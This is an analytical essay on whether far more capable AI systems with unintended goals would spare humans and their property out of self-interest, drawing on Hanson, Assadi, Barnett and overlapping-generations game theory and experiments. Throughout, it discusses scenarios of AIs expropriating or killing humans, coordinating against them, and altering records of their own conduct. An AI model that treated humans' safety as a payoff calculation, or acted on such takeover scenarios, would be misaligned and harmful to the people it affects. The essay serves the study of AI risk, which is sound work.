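# Obsolescence insurance: would AI systems that expect to be surpassed protect weaker agents, humans included?

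## What is the argument, and who has made it?

Obsolescence insurance is a proposed selfish reason why AI systems far more capable than humans might let humans live and keep what they own. An AI system that outclasses every human can expect newer systems to outclass it in turn. Once they do, it will own things it cannot defend and offer labour nobody wants to buy, so it would benefit from a general custom against robbing agents in that position. Humans will probably reach that position first, and an AI that joined in robbing them would damage a custom it will later need.

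The argument belongs to a wider debate about what happens if AI systems end up with goals that humans did not intend. Much of the writing on AI risk assumes that such systems would take human property and kill the owners, and concludes that everything depends on giving them the right values. The people who argue from obsolescence are looking for a protection that works even if the values are wrong. Two of them ask whether even a paperclip maximizer, the field's stock example of a machine that cares only about how many paperclips exist, could have reason to leave humans alone.

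A norm is a rule that people follow largely because they expect others to follow it and to hold breaches against them, whether or not it is also a law. The argument here concerns a protective norm, a shared rule against robbing or destroying agents who can no longer defend or support themselves. Expropriation is a collective decision to take a group's property, as when a government seizes all the farmland in a country. A single AI stealing from a single human is ordinary theft, which policing might deal with. A successor is a later and more capable AI system, whether or not the earlier one helped to build it. An agent is obsolete once newer agents outperform it at everything it could be paid or needed for.

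### The steps of the argument

1. AI systems will be surpassed. Each generation can expect successors that make it obsolete.
2. Being surpassed leaves an AI exposed. It still has property, but it lacks the strength to defend it and has no useful work to withhold.
3. A norm protecting outdated agents would cover the AI at that point.
4. Robbing humans, who will be the first outdated agents, would weaken that norm.
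5. Therefore AIs have a selfish reason to leave humans and their property alone.

No one has made the argument in quite this form. It usually takes up a few sentences within a case for something else. It concludes only that AIs have some reason, of unknown strength, to protect weaker agents. Whether that reason outweighs the gains from robbing them depends on how soon an AI expects to be weak, how much it cares about that period, and how far its own conduct would change what its successors do. This condition can be stated exactly using game theory.

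The people who have made this argument do not call it "insurance", but the label fits fairly well. The premium is whatever a strong AI gives up by not taking the property of the weak, and the payout is its own safety later. However, an ordinary insurer signs a contract and pays claims from the premiums it collects. Here humans receive the premium, and the payout has to come from successors that signed no contract and may have received no premium.

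### Hanson's retirees

Robin Hanson, an economist, published the oldest version of the argument in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay about "uploads", which are working copies of human brains running on computers. His version does not involve ageing. He asked why short people don't rise up tonight and kill all the tall people. His answer was that they know blond people might be next, that nobody can say where the killing would end, and that some of their best friends are tall. Hanson observed that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and concluded that uploads should live, work and trade among ordinary people.

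Hanson returned to the subject in 2009, after a workshop where some two dozen experts had mostly agreed that it was important to give future robots the right values. In "Prefer Law to Values", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compared choosing robots to choosing a country to move to. An emigrant would ask whether he could prosper there and whether the place kept theft and violence in check, rather than how its people answered a survey of values. While robots are roughly as capable as humans, humans should want law-abiding partners to trade with. Once robots are vastly more capable, the choice becomes more like picking a country to retire in, because a retiree has few skills to sell and mainly needs the locals to respect his property. Hanson thought that humans could live comfortably on their "retirement income" in such a world, provided robots kept the peace with humans by the same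 law that they used among themselves.

Many commenters asked why the robots would not simply exterminate the retirees. Hanson replied the next day, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, that everyone else could already do this to human retirees but does not. He argued that organising such an attack takes considerable resources, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. A first success also makes a second attack easier to organise, so everyone outside the first group of victims then has more to fear. A well-integrated group is harder still to attack, because its members hear of the plan early, retaliate against the people proposing it, and suggest other targets.

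This reasoning depends on agents fearing their contemporaries. A coalition that turned on retirees might turn on the sick next month, so nobody has to grow old for it to work. The comparison with retirement also suggests that the young spare the old because they expect to be old themselves. That reason fits robots badly, because no robot expects to become a human.

Hanson acknowledged this gap in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes an economy run by "ems", his later word for uploads. In the abstract of its chapter on humans, he called it a reasonable hope that ordinary humans become the retirees of that world. He conceded there that ems do not expect to become human, but added that "em retirees are vulnerable in similar ways to humans." This seems to be the earliest place in this line of writing where the strong agents foresee their own decline. The argument then doesn't need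 ems to expect to become human, but it must establish that the same rule protects both old ems and humans.

Bryan Caplan, another economist, challenged the hope with a calculation on Econlib (2016). Ems run so fast that they live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance over a human year would be about 40 percent. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after the em era, which would last a year or two. Caplan was not satisfied and asked whether his calculation was wrong.

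The calculation is sound if each generation makes a new decision about whether to keep the norm, at the same odds. It implies about a hundred generations in the year, so each generation's risk would have to stay near 0.1 percent to hold the total below 10 percent. This problem could be avoided if the odds improved as the norm aged, because every generation that kept it would give the next more reason to rely on it. That may happen, but Hanson did not argue for it in the exchange. Without that improvement, a motive that works nearly always is still not enough to protect humans, who have to outlast many generations of AIs.

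### Barnett and Assadi

Matthew Barnett applied the idea to AI systems in general on 10 March 2024, in *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"*. He distinguished between an AI that does what a human wants because it shares the human's values and one that does so for pay. If pay is enough, he argued, making AI safe is much easier than many people think. AIs could sell their labour and spend the income on their own goals, while humans lived off capital and legal privileges such as welfare.

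Under such an arrangement, the AIs need a reason not to take the capital. Barnett first suggested that AIs would inherit human cultural norms, and that expropriating humans would be as unpopular as expropriating the elderly is now, even though neither group could defend itself. He also thought that stealing from humans would erode the rule of law, which AIs would need for their own long-term plans. He added that AIs would "get old" too, as improved generations made them obsolete. That could give them a reason not to make a custom of robbing "the type of agent they may one day become."

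Here the decline comes from technical progress, so it threatens every AI that expects progress to continue, even if AIs undergo nothing like biological ageing. The argument depends heavily on what counts as a "type". Barnett put humans and outdated AIs in one class, the vulnerable old, and the AIs would have to do the same. He did not defend that step in the post, though he has since defended the wider argument in exchanges with critics.

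The longest treatment is *The case for AI property rights*, an essay by Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. The essay, last edited in January 2026, proposes that AIs with stable goals should be able to earn wages, own property and make contracts, which would give them something to lose from a revolution. Assadi also expects developers would try harder to align their systems if they had to rely on those systems to hand over their wages willingly. He cites Hanson's 2009 post as related.

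His leading example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of all rights and divide the proceeds, and they could win a war if it came to that. Assadi thinks the main deterrent is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. He also cites Soviet Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks did seize most land and industry. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent.

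The Russian case is weaker evidence than it looks. As Assadi notes, Russia was fighting a civil war. The Bolsheviks were also taking farms and factories from the people who ran them, whereas the humans in Assadi's scenario own things and do no work. A closer parallel would be a state that seized the wealth of idle owners and credibly left everyone else alone.

Assadi describes secure property as a focal point, an outcome that agents settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. On this view, whether AIs would respect property depends on whether some rival arrangement would be better for them and easy enough to switch to, not on whether they like humans or share any instinct for ownership. He points out that hunter-gatherers force good hunters to share their kills, so respect for property is hardly an innate human value either. He considers three rival arrangements: property for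 one superintelligent system alone, property only for systems with superhuman powers of coordination, and property only for AIs.

A single dominant system would have nobody to fear and so no reason to keep the rules. Assadi thinks such a system is unlikely, because he gives only a 5 to 10 percent chance to the runaway software improvement that might produce one. He also doesn't expect many AIs to act as a single agent, because they would still face commitment problems, where a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side can't guarantee how it will act later. He thinks AIs are most likely to side with one another against humans if humans deny them rights.

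In the essay, as in Hanson's early posts, the fear is mostly of other AIs that exist at the same time. The fear of successors is more prominent in the interview that Daniel Filan published in February 2026 as episode 48 of his podcast AXRP. Filan asked why AIs would not cut out only those who produce nothing. Assadi replied by describing three grades of AI, with A systems the weakest, B systems middling and C systems very good. The A systems do useful work now, but will probably do none one day, while still holding the property they saved up. They will then be in the same position as humans, and a norm that the useless can be liquidated is bad for anyone who is "planning to retire at some point."

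As Filan pointed out, this assumes that AI progress continues after humans have dropped out of the economy. Assadi thinks it probably will, but he offered other reasons AIs might protect humans if it stops. AIs might want to retire, or changing fashions might make them useless. Even a group of AIs that could never become obsolete might refrain from robbing humans, because weaker AIs alarmed by the robbery could strike or demand higher wages. He called the first two reasons speculative. The third is a different argument, since the strongest AIs would be protecting their labour supply rather than insuring against their own obsolescence.

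Filan also asked why people do not already behave this way. Humans kill pigs, and almost nobody refrains for fear of the example it sets for future AIs. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about more capable successors, while AIs will know that theirs are coming. That is a fair difference, but it only weakly answers the objection, because Filan's impression is that most people who work on AI risk, and so often think about successors, are not vegetarians.

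### Other reasons to spare the weak

Affection is the most familiar of these. In *Retiring Humans*, Hanson reports giving a talk to about seventy retired people, many of whom thought only empathy keeps the rest of society from killing retirees and taking their things. He thought they were overlooking economic reasons. Assadi expects AIs will probably be fond of humans, at least at first, but he leaves this out of his argument. An AI that loved humans would spare them even if it expected never to be surpassed, so its good conduct would not be evidence for obsolescence insurance.

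The argument from gains from trade is easy to confuse with obsolescence insurance because the two lead to similar proposals. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that present law traps humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off at peace. Contract and property rights would let the two sides make many small bargains, and the value of future bargains would eventually exceed anything either side could gain by attacking. This works only while humans have something to sell, but Salib and Goldstein think that will be true for longer than most people expect. AIs might become so productive that they would gain by leaving lesser tasks to humans, even tasks the AIs could do better.

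Assadi's argument allows for humans who live entirely on what they own and sell no labour, so it still applies after human work has lost all its value. By then, however, the precedent would be almost the only reason for AIs not to rob humans, since they would lose no useful trade by doing so. Salib and Goldstein give some reason to doubt that the precedent would be enough. They reject a bare right for AIs not to be switched off, partly because humans could not credibly promise to keep honouring it as the AIs grew more capable. A norm protecting idle humans looks much like that right with the roles reversed.

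Other arguments are simulation-based or acausal. In *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), for example, Alexey Turchin argues that an AI should spare humans because it may be inside a simulation that tests its benevolence, or because it would gain from an unspoken bargain among past and future minds to preserve their creators.

Two objections apply to obsolescence insurance in particular. First, the norm may protect outdated AIs but not humans. A reader raised this worry in a comment on Hanson's post, remarking that robots have an obvious shared trait to coordinate around. Second, successors may not honour the norm, since they took no part in making it and will be strong enough to ignore it by the time the older AI needs their help.

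## When does it pay a strong agent to protect a weak one it could rob?

Obsolescence insurance works only if a strong AI expects to lose more from setting a precedent than it could gain by robbing humans. Economists have long studied a similar problem, which is why young people support old ones.

That work goes back to Samuelson (1958), in *An exact consumption-loan model of interest*. *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2013) describes the model as one in which people live for two periods and each young person chooses how much to give to an old one. The old have nothing to offer in exchange, so only the next generation can repay a young person who gives, and it has promised nothing. HET Website's *Overlapping Generations* notes that the outcome of competitive trade in such a model is not Pareto-optimal, meaning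 that another arrangement would make some people better off and nobody worse off. Samuelson's full title mentions one remedy, "the social contrivance of money". Young people will sell goods for tokens if they expect the next generation to accept the tokens. Money would do little for an outdated AI, though, because successors strong enough to take its other property could also take its money.

Economists call this kind of situation an overlapping-generations game. Each player is strong for a time, then weak, and meets the next generation while weak. Strong AI systems have to refrain from taking, whereas the young in Samuelson's model have to give, but the incentives are much the same.

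### The condition

The model below is a home-made simplification. It borrows its structure from the economists, but neither they nor Hanson, Barnett or Assadi proposed it in this form. Humans are weak from the start. Each generation of AIs is strong first and, if successors surpass it, weak later. While it is strong it either robs the weak or spares them, and its successors then face the same choice about it. Six quantities matter:

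- c is what a strong agent gains by robbing the weak, after any costs of doing so.
- b is what the agent keeps during its own weak stage if its successors spare it.
- δ (delta) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present worth to the agent of one unit of benefit in its weak stage.
- q is the probability that successors will surpass the agent, so that it becomes weak at all.
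- p1 is the probability that those successors will spare the agent if it spared the weak.
- p0 is the probability that they will spare the agent if it robbed the weak.

An agent that spares the weak gains nothing now and expects δ·q·p1·b later. An agent that robs them gains c now and expects δ·q·p0·b later. If no successor surpasses it, it does equally well later whichever it chose, so that case drops out of the comparison. Sparing the weak therefore pays when

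δ · q · (p1 − p0) · b ≥ c

Most of the argument depends on the precedent effect, p1 − p0, which measures how much an agent's own treatment of the weak changes how its successors will treat it. For illustration, take c = 1, b = 20, and δ = q = 0.9, so that the AI expects to own twenty times what it could take from humans and is fairly sure of being weak one day.

| p1 | p0 | Precedent effect | Value of sparing | Choice when c = 1 |
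|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 1.62 | Spare |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.81 | Rob |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.62 | Spare |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.16 | Rob |

An AI that expects harsh treatment from its successors may still spare humans if good conduct raises its poor chances of kind treatment by ten percentage points. An AI that is almost certain of kind treatment robs them, because the robbery barely changes how its successors will treat it. An AI's trust in its successors therefore does not help humans by itself. An AI whose successors share its goals also lacks this motive to spare humans, since those successors would look after its interests however it had behaved. The players in *A "Super" Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2006) are related in roughly this way, because each has the preferences of a player who lives forever.

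With these numbers the break-even precedent effect is only about 0.062, but it rises the longer the AI expects to stay strong. If δ is 0.9 per year and the AI expects to stay strong for ten years, a unit of benefit in its weak stage is worth about 0.35 today, and the precedent effect has to reach about 0.16. Fast progress in AI would strengthen the motive to protect in this respect, by bringing the weak stage closer. Because the precedent effect cannot exceed 1, an AI with δ and q at 0.9 and b at 20 will rob whenever it can gain more than 16.2, however faithfully its successors follow the norm.

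Economists who study pensions impose a similar condition. In *Intergenerational Insurance* (2024), a planner chooses transfers between young and old that may depend on the history of economic shocks, but both groups must be willing to take part. The young will give now only if the transfers promised for their old age leave them at least as well off as they would be if they refused and managed alone.

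Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, applied the idea to workplaces. He showed that people with finite lives cooperate more in an organisation that lasts forever than a static model would predict, and that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. A strong AI that spares humans would be in a similar position to those workers, giving something up early in the hope of benefiting later.

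Even if robbing humans would damage a norm that AIs need, a single AI may have very little reason to refrain. Suppose a thousand AIs have equal influence on the norm, and universal robbery would reduce each one's later chance of safety from 1 to 0. Each AI's own conduct then shifts that chance by about 0.001 on average, far below the 0.062 that the condition requires. This matters less if the AIs decide together, as they would in an expropriation, because one decision then determines the whole effect. It also matters less if successors keep a record of what each AI did and treat it accordingly.

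### A known last generation

Suppose AI progress will stop after the fifth generation and everyone knows this in advance. The fifth generation will never be weak, so its q is 0. The left side of the condition is then 0, so the fifth generation robs the fourth however the fourth behaved while strong. The fourth can predict this, so its p1 and p0 are both 0, and it robs the third. The third can predict that, and so on back to the first, which robs the humans.

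Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, and it gives the same result for a thousand generations as for five. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a chapter on game theory, uses the name "Chainstore Paradox" for the similar finding that repeating certain games makes surprisingly little difference to how people should play them. In the original example, a chain store faces one potential competitor after another and wants to scare them off by fighting the first few. It has no reason to fight the last one, because there is nobody left to scare, so its threat to fight the one before isn't credible either.

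The unravelling can start with any final generation, meaning one that does not expect successors to surpass it or does not fear those that do, even if others follow it. In the numerical example, once q, the chance of being overtaken, falls below about 0.056, protecting the weaker agent is not worthwhile even with a perfect precedent effect of 1. If everyone could foresee that the tenth generation would put that chance at only 5 percent, the tenth would rob the ninth, and the chain would unravel from there, even if an eleventh generation later appeared.

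This makes Filan's worry about an end to AI progress more serious. If the AIs could tell roughly where progress would end, humans could be left unprotected even if progress continued for many generations after humans had dropped out of the economy. A known physical limit on AI capability might be enough for the AIs to predict that end.

However, backward induction needs a definite last generation to start from. Suppose each generation has a 10 percent chance of being the last and finds out only once it is strong. No generation can then be sure that its successor will be the last. A last generation will rob the one before it, so good conduct can give at most a 0.9 chance of safety. But if robbers have no chance of safety, the precedent effect is still 0.9, and sparing the weak is worth 14.58 against a gain of 1, so the chain of protection can hold. Backward induction also assumes that each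 generation reasons this way and expects all the others to do so, which is a strong assumption about agents that may be built very differently.

The lack of an end also explains how a chain of this kind could benefit everyone who takes part. Karl Shell's *Overlapping Generations* describes his 1971 result that the inefficiency in Samuelson's overlapping-generations model is due solely to the unbounded horizon. If there were a last generation, its young people would support the old and never receive support themselves. With no last generation, everyone who gives can also receive, so the open future that creates the unrealised gain also makes it possible for selfish agents to collect it.

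### Punishing only those who robbed the innocent

An open-ended chain of successors makes a protective norm possible, but successors still need a selfish reason to treat robbers worse than the innocent. Peter Hammond raised the question of whether apparent kindness might rest on such self-interest in the title of his chapter "Charity: Altruism or Cooperative Egoism?" (1975), in Phelps's collection *Altruism, Morality, and Economic Theory*. Later economists credit Hammond with starting a large literature on cooperation in lasting organisations, in which a chain of rewards and penalties links one generation to the next.

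The most obvious rule, to rob anyone who has robbed, fails because punishing a robber makes the punisher a robber too. Suppose the first AI generation robs the humans. If the second generation robs the first, as the rule requires, the third will rob the second. The second generation would gain 1 and give up a prospect worth 16.2, so it leaves the first generation alone. The first generation can foresee this, so the threat does not deter it.

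A better rule separates robbery from punishment. Everyone begins in good standing, and an agent loses its standing only by robbing someone who still has it. Strong agents spare the weak who are in good standing and rob the rest. An AI that robbed innocent humans would gain 1 but lose its standing and forfeit the 16.2, so it spares them. It does rob known robbers, because that leaves its standing intact. No generation gains by departing from the rule, so the threat to rob robbers is credible.

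Li and Lukyanov (2025), in *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*, analyse a rule of this kind. Their agents each meet one old partner while young and one young partner while old. A young agent who cheats a cooperating partner receives a mark that its next partner can see. An agent who refuses to cooperate with a cheat receives no mark. Selfish agents always cheat when old, because they have no later meeting, but some cooperate when young to reach old age with a clean record.

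In the robbery game, the punisher profits because it keeps what it takes. In many other games, punishing is a burden, so punishers need a reward. *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992) handles this by rewarding them after the wrongdoer has died. But when punishment is profitable, a strong AI has a reason to find the weak guilty, since it may then keep their property. Humans would also have to be in good standing to be protected, and an AI looking for an excuse to rob them could cite their treatment of pigs.

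The first strong AIs might also rob the humans and then declare that the norm begins with them, but an argument in Prescott and Ríos-Rull's *On the Equilibrium Concept for Overlapping Generations Organizations* (2000) suggests that this would fail. They argue that if beliefs are rational and the environment stays the same, any later generation in the first generation's situation must do as well as the first did. If the first generation can rob its predecessors and still be protected, so can the second, which leaves the first without protection. The first AIs could claim that robbing humans is a different situation from robbing old AIs, which raises the question of whom the norm covers.

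Kandori's result suggests that rewards and penalties can support a great deal of cooperation. He proved a folk theorem, a type of result in game theory showing that self-interested players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes when a game continues indefinitely. In his version, each player lives for a finite time and overlaps with others, and almost any mutually beneficial outcome can be sustained if the lives and overlaps are long enough. The overlap could be too short for AIs if a new generation makes the old one powerless almost at once, since the old would have little time to reward or punish anybody. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that Kandori also assumed every player knows everything that happened before.

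### When successors know only the recent past

The rule about standing works only with some knowledge of the past. If the third generation sees that the second robbed the first, it needs to know whether the first had robbed the humans. If so, the second was punishing a robber and deserves protection, but otherwise it was a robber itself.

Suppose each generation sees only what the generation just before it did, so the second knows whether the first robbed the humans but the third will not. The second generation's prospects then depend only on its own choice. Robbing the first generation brings it the same gain and the same risk whether or not the first robbed the humans, so it has no reason to treat the two cases differently. If it treats them alike, p1 equals p0, the precedent effect is 0, and the first generation robs the humans.

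The one exception is if the second generation were exactly indifferent between robbing and sparing, because it could then choose at random and spare the innocent slightly more often than the guilty. In the numerical example, every generation might always spare the innocent and spare robbers about 94 percent of the time. The precedent effect would then be about 0.062, the break-even figure, so every generation would be indifferent and the pattern would sustain itself.

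Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, found that in Samuelson's model, under mild limits on what people know about the past, no equilibrium without randomising can support transfers to the old. Equilibria with randomising can, even when people know very little, but he concluded that they are not robust. If each AI has a small reason, unknown to the others, to prefer robbing or sparing on a given day, almost none is exactly indifferent. Those that slightly prefer robbing rob everyone and the rest spare everyone, whatever the victim's record, so the precedent effect disappears again.

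Fifteen years later, Bhaskar and colleagues extended the result to a broad class of games in which players move one at a time and can see only a limited distance into the past. Suppose AIs remember the last hundred generations. The hundredth generation after a robbery is the last that can know of it, and it gains nothing by acting on that knowledge, because no later generation will know whether it acted rightly. The ninety-ninth can therefore expect no reward for acting on it either, and so on back to the robbery. Limited memory thus removes the incentive to respond to the robbery, just as a known last generation would, even though new generations keep coming. The only equilibria that survive small private shocks are those where players ignore any part of the past that no longer affects their payoffs. In Samuelson's original model, where the young can give any amount, transfers can survive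 with short memories, but they vanish once such shocks are added.

Yoon (2001) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*. In certain classes of games, cooperation cannot last if newcomers can observe only recent history.

Bhaskar and colleagues show that their result fails when several players move at once, because two players who condition on the past at the same moment can reinforce each other. A generation of many AIs deciding simultaneously might therefore avoid the problem.

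They also show that vaguer information can help. In their example, each player chooses whether to give, at a cost of 1, and gets 2 if the next player gives. Each player sees only how many of the last two players gave. If everyone gives only after seeing that both did, the giving can continue indefinitely. A player who sees that only one gave cannot tell which. If the player believes the most recent one refused, giving is pointless, because the next player will again see only one giver and refuse. The player therefore refuses too, which makes the threat to refuse credible.

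That example resembles the informal story in which one robbery makes everyone less confident in property. It is also brittle, because a single refusal ends cooperation for good. Caplan's point about small risks adding up over the generations would then apply to AIs too, since the first lapse would harm the humans and end the protection of every later AI. The rule about standing is more forgiving to AIs, since cooperation continues after the robber is punished, but the humans get nothing back.

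Successors could use a reliable mark of whether each agent is in good standing instead of its full history, because the mark already accounts for whether the agent's victims deserved their treatment. Errors in the mark reduce the precedent effect. If a robber's bad mark disappears with probability r, and an innocent agent gets one by mistake with probability e, the precedent effect under the standing rule is 1 − r − e. With the example's numbers and no mistaken marks, the incentive survives even if 90 percent of robbers escape with a clean record, but not if all of them do. Li and Lukyanov prove the corresponding result in their model, where every selfish young agent cheats if the marks always disappear before the next meeting.

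The harder problem is who would keep the labels accurate. AIs could probably store far more detailed records than human societies have had, but a strong AI might be able to alter the records of its own conduct. Lagunoff and Matsui (2001), in *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games*, study organisations whose new members did not witness what happened before they arrived, so memory and communication become part of the problem. Bhaskar and colleagues doubt that strategic communication would let players know about events arbitrarily far in the past. Even where each player can inform a successor, there is an equilibrium in which nobody does. They give the example of a retiring owner selling a firm, who has a reason to report whichever history would fetch the highest price. An AI that had robbed humans would similarly prefer its successors to believe that it hadn't, or that the humans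 had deserved it.

### Why protection is possible but not assured

Even with perfect records and no end to the succession in sight, the weak may get no protection. Suppose every generation expects its successors to rob it whatever it does. Then p1 and p0 are both 0, robbing is the best choice, and each generation proves the expectation correct. Universal robbery is therefore an equilibrium of the same game as the protective norm. Universal, unconditional mercy is not an equilibrium, because an AI certain to receive mercy would have no reason to show it. *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (2001) notes that cooperation can be an equilibrium, then adds, "But, of course, there are other equilibria." In one of them, AIs protect each other and rob humans.

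A folk theorem can show that a protective norm is consistent with self-interest, but not that selfish agents will adopt one. That also depends on what they expect of each other. In Li and Lukyanov's model, two agents who cooperate get 1 each, and an agent who cheats a cooperator gets more than 1. Some agents are honest and always cooperate with a partner whose record is clean. When the gain from cheating is 3 and between half and two thirds of agents are honest, the model has one equilibrium where all the selfish young cooperate with partners who have clean records, and another where none do. If 55 percent of agents are honest, the tipping point between the two is an expectation that about 45 percent of the selfish young will cooperate. When agents expect less cooperation than that, repeated adjustment takes cooperation among the selfish young down to zero, and when they expect more, it rises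 until all of them cooperate. If 60 percent are honest, the tipping point drops to about 24 percent.

So a modest increase in honest agents makes the good outcome much easier to reach. For AIs, the honest agents would be systems that keep the norm whether or not it benefits them. The exact shares don't carry over to AIs, because old agents in Li and Lukyanov's model can still cheat the young who trust them, which makes cooperation there riskier than sparing a helpless AI or human would be.

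Li and Lukyanov also consider selfish agents who judge each action by its worst possible result. Nearly all of these agents cheat, since in the worst case cooperation only exposes them to a loss. Likewise, in the robbery game, an AI that plans for the worst will assume that its successors will rob it whatever it does, so its precedent effect is 0 and it will rob the weak while it can. An AI has this motive to protect the weak only if it worries enough about its successors to want protection and thinks it can earn some. The first AIs strong enough to rob humans would have no record of how earlier AIs treated one another, so they would have to base their expectations on something else, perhaps on how human generations have behaved.

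## Does expecting to grow old make people protect the old?

Working people could stop supporting the retired or vote to take their property, but nearly all of them expect to be old one day. If that expectation protects the old, people should support the old in the hope of earning the same treatment, and the next generation should reward those who did. Economists have looked for both behaviours in laboratory experiments since the 1990s. They have found a lot of generosity towards the old, but little sign that it works as insurance.

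### Gifts that earned no reward

*Preferences for Redistribution and Pensions* (Tausch, Potters and Riedl, 2010) describes an early test by Eline van der Heijden and three colleagues. Players had a high income in youth, a low one in old age and no way to save, so the old depended on gifts from the young, as in Samuelson's model. A player's payoff would have been 9 without gifts and 25 under the best possible pattern of gifts.

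Players averaged 21, three quarters of the possible gain. However, those who gave more while young did not receive more when old, so the model's precedent effect was about zero.

The experiment also had two versions, and only in one could each young player see how much the old player had given when young. The average gift was the same in both, although people who gave to earn a reward should have given less when the next player couldn't see their gift. Players who gave when their gift was hidden may have been kind, or may have thought that everyone ought to do their part, but they weren't giving to secure protection for themselves in old age.

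*Transfers and reciprocity in overlapping generations experiments* (1995), a paper on the same question, reported weak signs that players rewarded past generosity. It found that hiding the record made little difference and gifts stayed fairly high among experienced players. Its explanation is that players treated the game as a public good, something that benefits the whole group if enough people contribute.

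*The Poverty Game and the Pension Game* (1998), by van der Heijden and colleagues, compared two games. In the Poverty Game, two players give to each other, so each can repay the other directly. In the Pension Game, each player gives to the previous player and depends on the next one for a gift. In both games, people gave substantial amounts, and the size of their gifts was unrelated to what they had received. They gave more in the Pension Game, which is hard to explain if people give mainly to get something back, because that is easier to arrange when two players can repay each other.

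The monitoring experiment had a known end, so selfish players reasoning backward from the last round would give nothing in either version. People gave anyway, which suggests that humans don't follow that reasoning very far or don't care only about their own payoff. It is not obvious that either would be true of an advanced AI. The same people also played the game several times, which may have given them other reasons to be generous. A fairer test of the insurance motive would use a game in which selfish players could rationally protect one another.

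### A game in which insurance could work

Theo Offerman, Jan Potters and Harrie Verbon built such a game in *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment*. Players stood in a line, and each decided at most once whether to give to the player before them. After each decision, the line had a 90 percent chance of continuing, so nobody knew who would be last. Each player could see all earlier decisions. The payoffs, in Dutch guilders, were as follows.

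| | Next player gives | Next player refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Player gives | 50 | 15 |
| Player refuses | 70 | 30 |

A player who thinks the next one will ignore the record should refuse, because refusing earns more in both columns. But if the next player will give only to those who gave, giving earns 50 and refusing earns 30. Selfish players could therefore keep giving indefinitely.

In the basic version, only 5 of the 31 decisions, or 16 percent, were to give. Givers earned an average of 15 guilders, the worst possible result, while those who refused earned about 37. The experimenters also had all 39 people in this version, including some whose turn never came, write down a complete strategy in advance. Twenty-eight wrote that they would always refuse and five that they would always give. Only two wrote anything resembling a rule that rewards givers and punishes refusers.

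Perhaps the players had not understood the point of the game, so the experimenters gave another 38 people a recommendation, based on a suggestion from an earlier participant, to give if everyone before them had given and otherwise to refuse. It explained why following this rule would be in each player's interest if everybody else followed it. Players then gave in 11 of 30 decisions, or 37 percent. The difference was only marginally significant, with four lines of players in each version. The number who planned always to refuse fell to 16 of 38, and according to the 1998 working paper, 20 wrote some conditional rule. The abstract of the published version is more pessimistic, stating that most players still used safe strategies that ignored history.

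This second group did show a precedent effect. Players gave after 60 percent of gifts but after only 29 percent of refusals. Even so, refusing paid better, at an average of 42.50 guilders against 36 for giving. If refusers had never received gifts, givers would have needed only a 43 percent chance of receiving one to come out ahead, and they received one 60 percent of the time. But refusers also received gifts fairly often. At the givers' 60 percent rate, giving would have paid better only if refusers had received gifts less than 15 percent of the time.

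Five of the eleven gifts came from players who had written down the recommended rule, which told them to refuse, but gave anyway when their turn came. The experimenters suspect that these players realised how grim the rule was only when they had to apply it. Their mercy helped the recipients but gave every player more reason to refuse. AIs with a human reluctance to punish might weaken their own protective norm in the same way, although that reluctance would presumably also make them less inclined to rob humans.

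A rule based on good standing, which punishes refusers but not those who punish them, should avoid some of the damage. Only one person in each version of the experiment came up with a variant of it. The experimenters tested the rule in simulations that linked the second group's written strategies in random order a million times. With the recommended rule, the rate of giving started at 37 percent and soon fell to 7 percent, because each stubborn refuser led every strict player who came later to refuse too. With the standing rule instead, giving averaged 23 percent. An individual player still did slightly better by always refusing, earning about 36 guilders on average rather than 34, with much less risk.

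It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to AIs. The failure arose partly because few people thought of a conditional strategy unaided, and advanced AIs would surely think of it. But a clever, selfish AI placed among these players would have refused, since 42 percent of them were going to refuse whatever happened. The experiments were also small, with modest sums at stake, and the players could not talk to their successors or build up a custom over many generations.

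Two other experiments had similar results. *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) compared groups that replaced one member at a time with groups that replaced both members at once. Cremer's theory suggests that the staggered groups should cooperate more, because a newcomer can reward or punish the member who stays. Newcomers to the staggered groups took the group's history into account, but not enough to raise cooperation substantially.

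In *Are Family Transfers Crowded Out by Public Transfers?*, Güth, Offerman and colleagues let each generation support its parents and pay grants that raised its children's later earnings. Tausch and colleagues report that the support a generation later received was only weakly related to how it had treated its parents or its children. The result about children may matter for AIs that help to build their successors and might hope for gratitude, since the human players showed little.

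### When people can avoid relying on successors

In another experiment, van der Heijden, Nelissen and colleagues (1997), in *Intergenerational Transfers and Private Savings*, let players save for themselves as well as give to the old. Players gradually stopped giving, even though gifts provided for old age more efficiently, so the group as a whole was worse off. Tausch and colleagues think saving appealed to players because it didn't depend on the next generation continuing to give.

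People are also less willing to join an arrangement that others can leave. In Barr and Genicot's field experiment in Zimbabwe, reviewed by Tausch and colleagues, villagers could form groups to pool their winnings from a gamble. When members had to stay whatever happened, 31 percent declined to join, compared with about 60 percent when members could leave after seeing their own result. Obsolescence insurance is closer to the second arrangement, since nothing binds the successors who are supposed to provide the protection.

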